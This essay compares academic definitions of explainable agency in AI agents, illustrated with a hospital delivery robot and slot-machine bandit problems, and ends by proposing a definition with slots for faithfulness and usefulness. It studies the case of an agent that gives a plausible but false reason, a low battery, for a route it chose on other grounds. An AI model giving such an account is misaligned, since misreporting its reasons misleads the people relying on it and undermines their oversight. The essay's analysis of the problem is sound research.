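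The 2024 seminar's taxonomy expands on the three things its groups wanted to explain: the decision sequence, the algorithm and the environment. The decision sequence includes the agent's states, actions and goals, and whatever led to them, such as instructions from people. The environment includes the agent's model of the world, how it formed that model, and any mismatch between the model and reality. The robot's model would have such a mismatch if something blocked the short corridor on only one day in ten. Before explaining anything, a program would also have to work out what the user wants to know, the user's role and expertise, and how best to present the answer. The taxonomy sets no condition an explanation must meet.

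### Which systems count as agents

In their 2026 overview, Baier and colleagues accept that one could in theory treat every AI system as an agent. Under that definition, explainable agency would mean the same as explainable AI. The seminar's reinforcement learning group defined an agent more narrowly, as a system with an internal state that acts in response to that state and to what it last observed. They thought a problem was really sequential only if the environment also had a state that could change.

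They illustrated this with the multi-armed bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines whose odds it doesn't know. If the odds drift, the agent must track the changes, and the group agreed that this was sequential decision-making. If the odds are fixed, the environment never changes, so the problem doesn't meet their criterion.

Suppose machine A paid out on 8 of its first 10 plays and 2 of its next 10, while machine B paid out on 4 of every 10 throughout. If the odds are fixed, the order of the results is irrelevant, and the agent has reason to play A because it paid out 10 times in 20 and B only 8. If the odds drift, A's recent record of 2 in 10 is a better guide, and the agent has reason to play B. To explain that choice, the agent would have to mention when A paid out and that it expects the odds to change.

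However, an agent facing fixed odds also needs its history to explain its choices. It might play a third machine that it has tried only once to learn more about it, and the result will affect its later choices. The seminar's general definition of sequential decision-making seems to include this case, since it requires only a series of related decisions in which earlier ones can influence later ones. This is the better boundary for explainable agency because it includes agents whose choices are connected only by what they have learned, but excludes a classifier that judges each loan application separately.

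### What the explanation is about

Langley's definition concerns an agent's choices, Rosenfeld and Richardson's concerns an algorithm's logic, and Ciatto and colleagues' mostly concerns a model. Even for a single choice, the right explanation depends on the exact question asked.

A claim that an agent "can explain its actions" means little until someone specifies which question the explanation must answer. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, treats an explanation as a set of factors, each of which is a desire, a belief or a valuing (a preference). In one example, an agent that wants coffee fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. A correct answer to why it fetched its own card has six factors, including that Ann was not in her office and that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to the shop's. If the question is why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's,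 a correct answer has only two factors, that it had a card and that it preferred to use its own.

### Who does the explaining

*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) allows the explanation to come from the system itself, another system or a human expert, as long as one of them can produce it. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, also separate the system that explains from the system it explains, and call a system self-explainable when the two are the same. In their example, Bob tries to order from a smart coffee machine and gives up, and an app on his phone later tells him that the order failed because the machine was still being cleaned.

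A definition of explainable agency is too easy to meet if it lets human experts produce the explanations. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* describes a service robot whose planner logs what it did and why, but whose developers have to assemble each explanation by hand. The log makes their explanations reliable, but a nurse who asked a question during a shift would have to wait for a developer to answer it.

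Requiring the agent itself to produce explanations would be too strict, because where an agent ends depends partly on how it is described. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), a BDI agent makes the decisions and a separate component builds the explanations. The architecture groups the two as a "Central Executive" and sends all the system's information there. An engineer could call the explaining component part of the agent or a tool attached to it, and the nurse would hear the same explanation. It matters more that this component receives the information behind each decision. A definition can require automatic explanations without requiring them to come from the program that made the decision.

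### Faithfulness

Langley takes the strictest position. When people can't interpret how an agent makes its decisions, Langley rejects a plausible account composed afterwards and requires genuine insight into the agent's reasons. Langley concludes that agents must decide in transparent ways and that opaque policies learned from large training sets "will not suffice".

The argument against rationalisations is convincing, because a definition that accepted the robot's battery claim would be of little use to the nurse. But that argument doesn't require the definition to exclude every opaque policy. A separate program could offer an explanation of the policy, and an engineer could test that explanation by changing the inputs and running the policy again. These tests cover only the situations the engineer tries, and the policy may never have compared any alternatives, so an agent that is transparent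 by design is still safer. That is a good reason to build transparent agents, but it doesn't justify a definition that excludes all others.

Ciatto and colleagues ask for much less. Their first condition compares only outputs, and they allow Z to be a single input. On today's trip, the rule "take the long corridor when the battery is low" gives the same result as the robot, so the difference is zero. The rule is also easy to understand, so the false claim about the battery would meet both conditions. It would fail if Z also included a trip with a low battery and p at 0.1, because the robot would then take the short corridor.

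The scoresheet suggests a similar test for any system. An evaluator looks for two situations in which the system acts differently, then checks whether its explanation of one action mentions only features the situations share. If a robot's battery is low on two trips but it takes the long corridor on only one, the low battery can't be the whole reason for that choice.

Leue and colleagues also require the information in an explanation to be "provably correct", meaning it must follow from provably correct models of the system and its context. They acknowledge that a completely correct model of the context is a problem. Suppose the robot's estimate of 0.4 is wrong and the true figure is 0.1. Read strictly, their requirement would rule out an explanation based on the 0.4. But the robot chose the long corridor because of that estimate, and the nurse needs to hear it to discover the mistake. An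 explanation should accurately describe why the agent made its decision, even when the reason was a false belief about the world.

### Reasons and causes

Langley asks for reasons, whereas *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes a definition of explanation as "an assignment of causal responsibility". The robot's claim about the battery is worded as a reason, but it does not mention anything that caused the choice.

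A shared definition could require every explanation to name causes, but require reasons only when the agent stores beliefs, goals or preferences. Any reason given would also have to be one of the causes. The factors in Winikoff's explanations have the form of such reasons, and an engineer could check whether each one is a cause by removing it and rerunning the agent. For a network with no stored beliefs, the explanation would have to name inputs or past events.

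Some reasons refer to a society's rules. Langley says that an agent has normative agency if it follows its society's norms as far as possible, and justified agency if it also explains its activities in terms of those norms. In Langley's example, a driver speeds and runs red lights to get a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, and later explains that saving a life mattered more than traffic laws. Langley hypothesizes that any system with both explainable and normative agency will have justified agency without further work. This could be false, since norms may need a richer kind of explanation than goals do, and Langley proposes testing it by building the two abilities separately and then combining them. Rosenfeld and Richardson use "justification" differently, to mean an argument for accepting a decision, whether or not the argument reflects how the system made it. A robot that gave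 way to patients only by accident could justify this in their sense by citing the hospital's rules, but it would not have justified agency in Langley's sense.

### Audiences and measures of success

Leue and colleagues compare four earlier definitions of an explanation. One requires that an explanation make any representative of the target group understand, so a robot that only 19 out of 20 nurses understood would not have explained itself. Another requires only that an explanation contribute to understanding, which almost any true statement could do. Leue and colleagues choose the weaker wording but add that the contribution must be measurable.

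The groups are not always distinct. The scoresheet cites interviews in which people took on the viewpoints of different roles at different times. A nurse who reports a fault, for instance, may briefly need the details an engineer would want. It is therefore safer to describe an audience by its members' knowledge and goals than by their jobs.

Some definitions of success give a yes or no. *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026) uses a framework in which a listener with a model M_A and beliefs B_A can't account for an event T. An explanation X succeeds if

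M_A, B_A + X ⊨ T,

which means that T follows once X is added to what the listener believes. The nurse can derive the choice of the long corridor once she learns that p is 0.4. She could also derive it from the false statement that the short corridor is closed. The framework expects the explainer to rely on its own model and beliefs, but the formula doesn't enforce this.

Other approaches rate systems by degree. According to the scoresheet, a transparency standard from the engineering organisation IEEE rates systems from 0 to 5 for end users. A system reaches level 3 if it can answer "why?" about specific cases and level 4 if it can answer "what if?". These levels don't measure whether the answers are true. When the scoresheet's developers tried it on ChatGPT, ChatGPT did well on the range of questions it could answer, but the developers had no information on whether its answers gave the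 real reasons.

A definition also needs a comparison with giving no explanation. Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred contrastive answers and that these increased their trust, but no clear benefit from giving an explanation over giving none. In some situations, a full explanation was worse than none. Comparing only different explanations would not have shown this.

Human studies, which Tulli and Aha's book recommends, can show whether an explanation helped people, but participants usually can't tell whether it was faithful. A definition therefore needs separate measures of faithfulness and usability. Suppose a rationaliser scores 0.1 for faithfulness and 0.9 for usability, while a planner that gives faithful but baffling explanations scores 0.9 and 0.1. Both average 0.5, but the rationaliser needs more faithful explanations and the planner needs clearer ones.

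### Six hard cases

Some of the definitions already differ on the battery claim, the opaque policy and the two slot-machine problems. Two more cases test whether an explanation has to answer a question and whether anyone has to understand it.

Baier and colleagues count movement as a way for a robot to communicate. The hospital robot might turn towards the long corridor well before the junction so that the nurse can see where it is heading. This shows her what it intends to do, but not why, and she can't ask. The movement would not meet Langley's definition. It might meet the broadest definition from Ciatto and colleagues, because a clearer path is an object that is easier to interpret. It would not meet their definition for models, because the path is not a simpler version of the robot's model.

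The truthful planner answers every question by printing all 10,000 routes it compared. The answer is faithful because every line is accurate, but it is not explicit in Rosenfeld and Richardson's sense. Langley also expects an agent to translate its records into an understandable form and omit unnecessary detail.

The table gives verdicts on whether each system could count as explainable. Two are explicit in the sources: Langley rules out the opaque policy, and the seminar's reinforcement learning group includes the drifting odds. Most of the other verdicts are inferences from the wording of the definitions. The slot machine verdicts assume that the agent gives faithful and clear reasons.

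| Case | Langley | Tulli and Aha | Rosenfeld and Richardson | Ciatto and colleagues | 2024 seminar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing rationaliser | No | No, but it might do well in human studies | No | Yes, if tested on one input | Not settled |
| Opaque policy with a separate explaining tool | No | Unclear | Yes, but not transparent | Yes, if the outputs are close | Yes |
| Slot machines with drifting odds | Yes | Yes | In words, but not in the formula | Yes | Yes |
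| Slot machines with fixed odds | Yes | Yes | In words, but not in the formula | Yes | No for one group, yes by the general definition |
| Robot that shows its intent only by moving | No | No | No | Only by the broadest definition | Yes |
| Truthful planner nobody can follow | No | No | No | No | Not settled |

The definitions disagree most about the opaque policy. This is also the most important case in practice, because networks now control so many agents.

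### A definition with open slots

The following definition is a synthesis of these proposals, not a published definition.

*An agent has explainable agency for a given question and audience if, when a member of that audience asks the question, the agent or a program connected to it automatically gives an account of what led to the agent's choices. The account must pass a stated test of faithfulness, and it must help the audience do better on a stated measure than they would without it.*

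The synthesized definition has five slots: the system, the question, the audience, the faithfulness test and the measure. The definition by Leue and colleagues is similar, with slots for the explaining system, the system it explains, the subject, the context, the audience and the goal. The synthesized definition replaces their provable correctness with faithfulness and adds a comparison with giving no explanation.

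Researchers could fill the slots as they liked, within three limits. The system must make a series of choices in which earlier ones can affect later ones. The faithfulness test must include at least one case in which the stated reason is absent or different, because the battery claim would pass a test on today's trip alone. The measure must be something people can get right or wrong, such as a prediction, because people can be satisfied with an explanation that taught them nothing.

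The result is two numbers, one for faithfulness and one for improvement. Suppose an engineer tests ten of the robot's stated reasons and finds that nine made a difference to its choices, so the robot scores 0.9 for faithfulness. Of 20 nurses who hear its explanations, 15 correctly predict its next route, compared with 10 of another 20 who hear none. Its improvement score is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. A hospital that needed a yes-or-no answer could set a minimum for each score, perhaps 0.8 for faithfulness and 0.2 for improvement.

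Each subfield could fill in the definition for the hospital robot without changing the answer it already gives.

| Slot | Machine learning | Planning | Intelligent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | A network that chooses the corridor, with a separate attribution program | A planner that explains plans from its own model | A BDI program that keeps a log |
| Question | Which inputs led to the long corridor? | Why the long corridor rather than the short one? | Which belief and goal led to the long corridor? |
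| Audience | Engineers looking for faults | Nurses who know the building but not the robot's estimates | New staff learning to work with the robot |
| Faithfulness test | Change each input in turn and rerun the network | Set p to 0.1 and plan again, to see if the route changes | Replace the belief with "probably clear" and rerun the program |
| Measure | Share of deliberately planted faults that they find | Share who correctly predict tomorrow's route | Share who correctly say what the robot would do if the corridor were clear |

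Machine learning researchers would have to give up the most. Explanations of rejected loans and single scans would remain part of explainable AI but would no longer count as explainable agency. Tests without participants could meet the definition's faithfulness requirement but could not serve as its measure, so researchers would need to study a new attribution method with engineers or other users before claiming that it made an agent explainable. Researchers who work mainly on classifiers might reasonably decide to ignore the definition.

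Planning researchers would have to do more than show that an explanation is complete. They would need a study to find out whether real nurses can follow the correction that model reconciliation selects. The choice of measure could also change the explanation, since nurses who have to predict tomorrow's route need the longer one that mentions the battery. When planning methods explain a learned policy, researchers would also have to show that the policy chose the route for the stated reason, not only that the route was the best available.

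Researchers on intelligent agents would have to accept explanations that don't mention beliefs or goals. They would also have to give up Langley's exclusion of opaque policies, since a network with a separate explaining program could qualify by passing the tests. Their own systems would have to pass the same tests. Much of their current evidence consists of ratings of written explanations, which could not serve as the definition's test of faithfulness or as its measure.

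Because the slots are open, a team could choose an easy question, an expert audience and a lenient test, then announce that its agent was explainable. Anyone reading the claim would at least see those choices. The scores in the three columns also can't be compared with one another, because finding a fault and predicting a route are different tasks. To compare the methods, researchers would need to agree on one question, one audience and one measure. For example, they could ask nurses to predict tomorrow's route after giving some of them the attribution scores, some the corrected estimate, some the belief and goal, and some no explanation.
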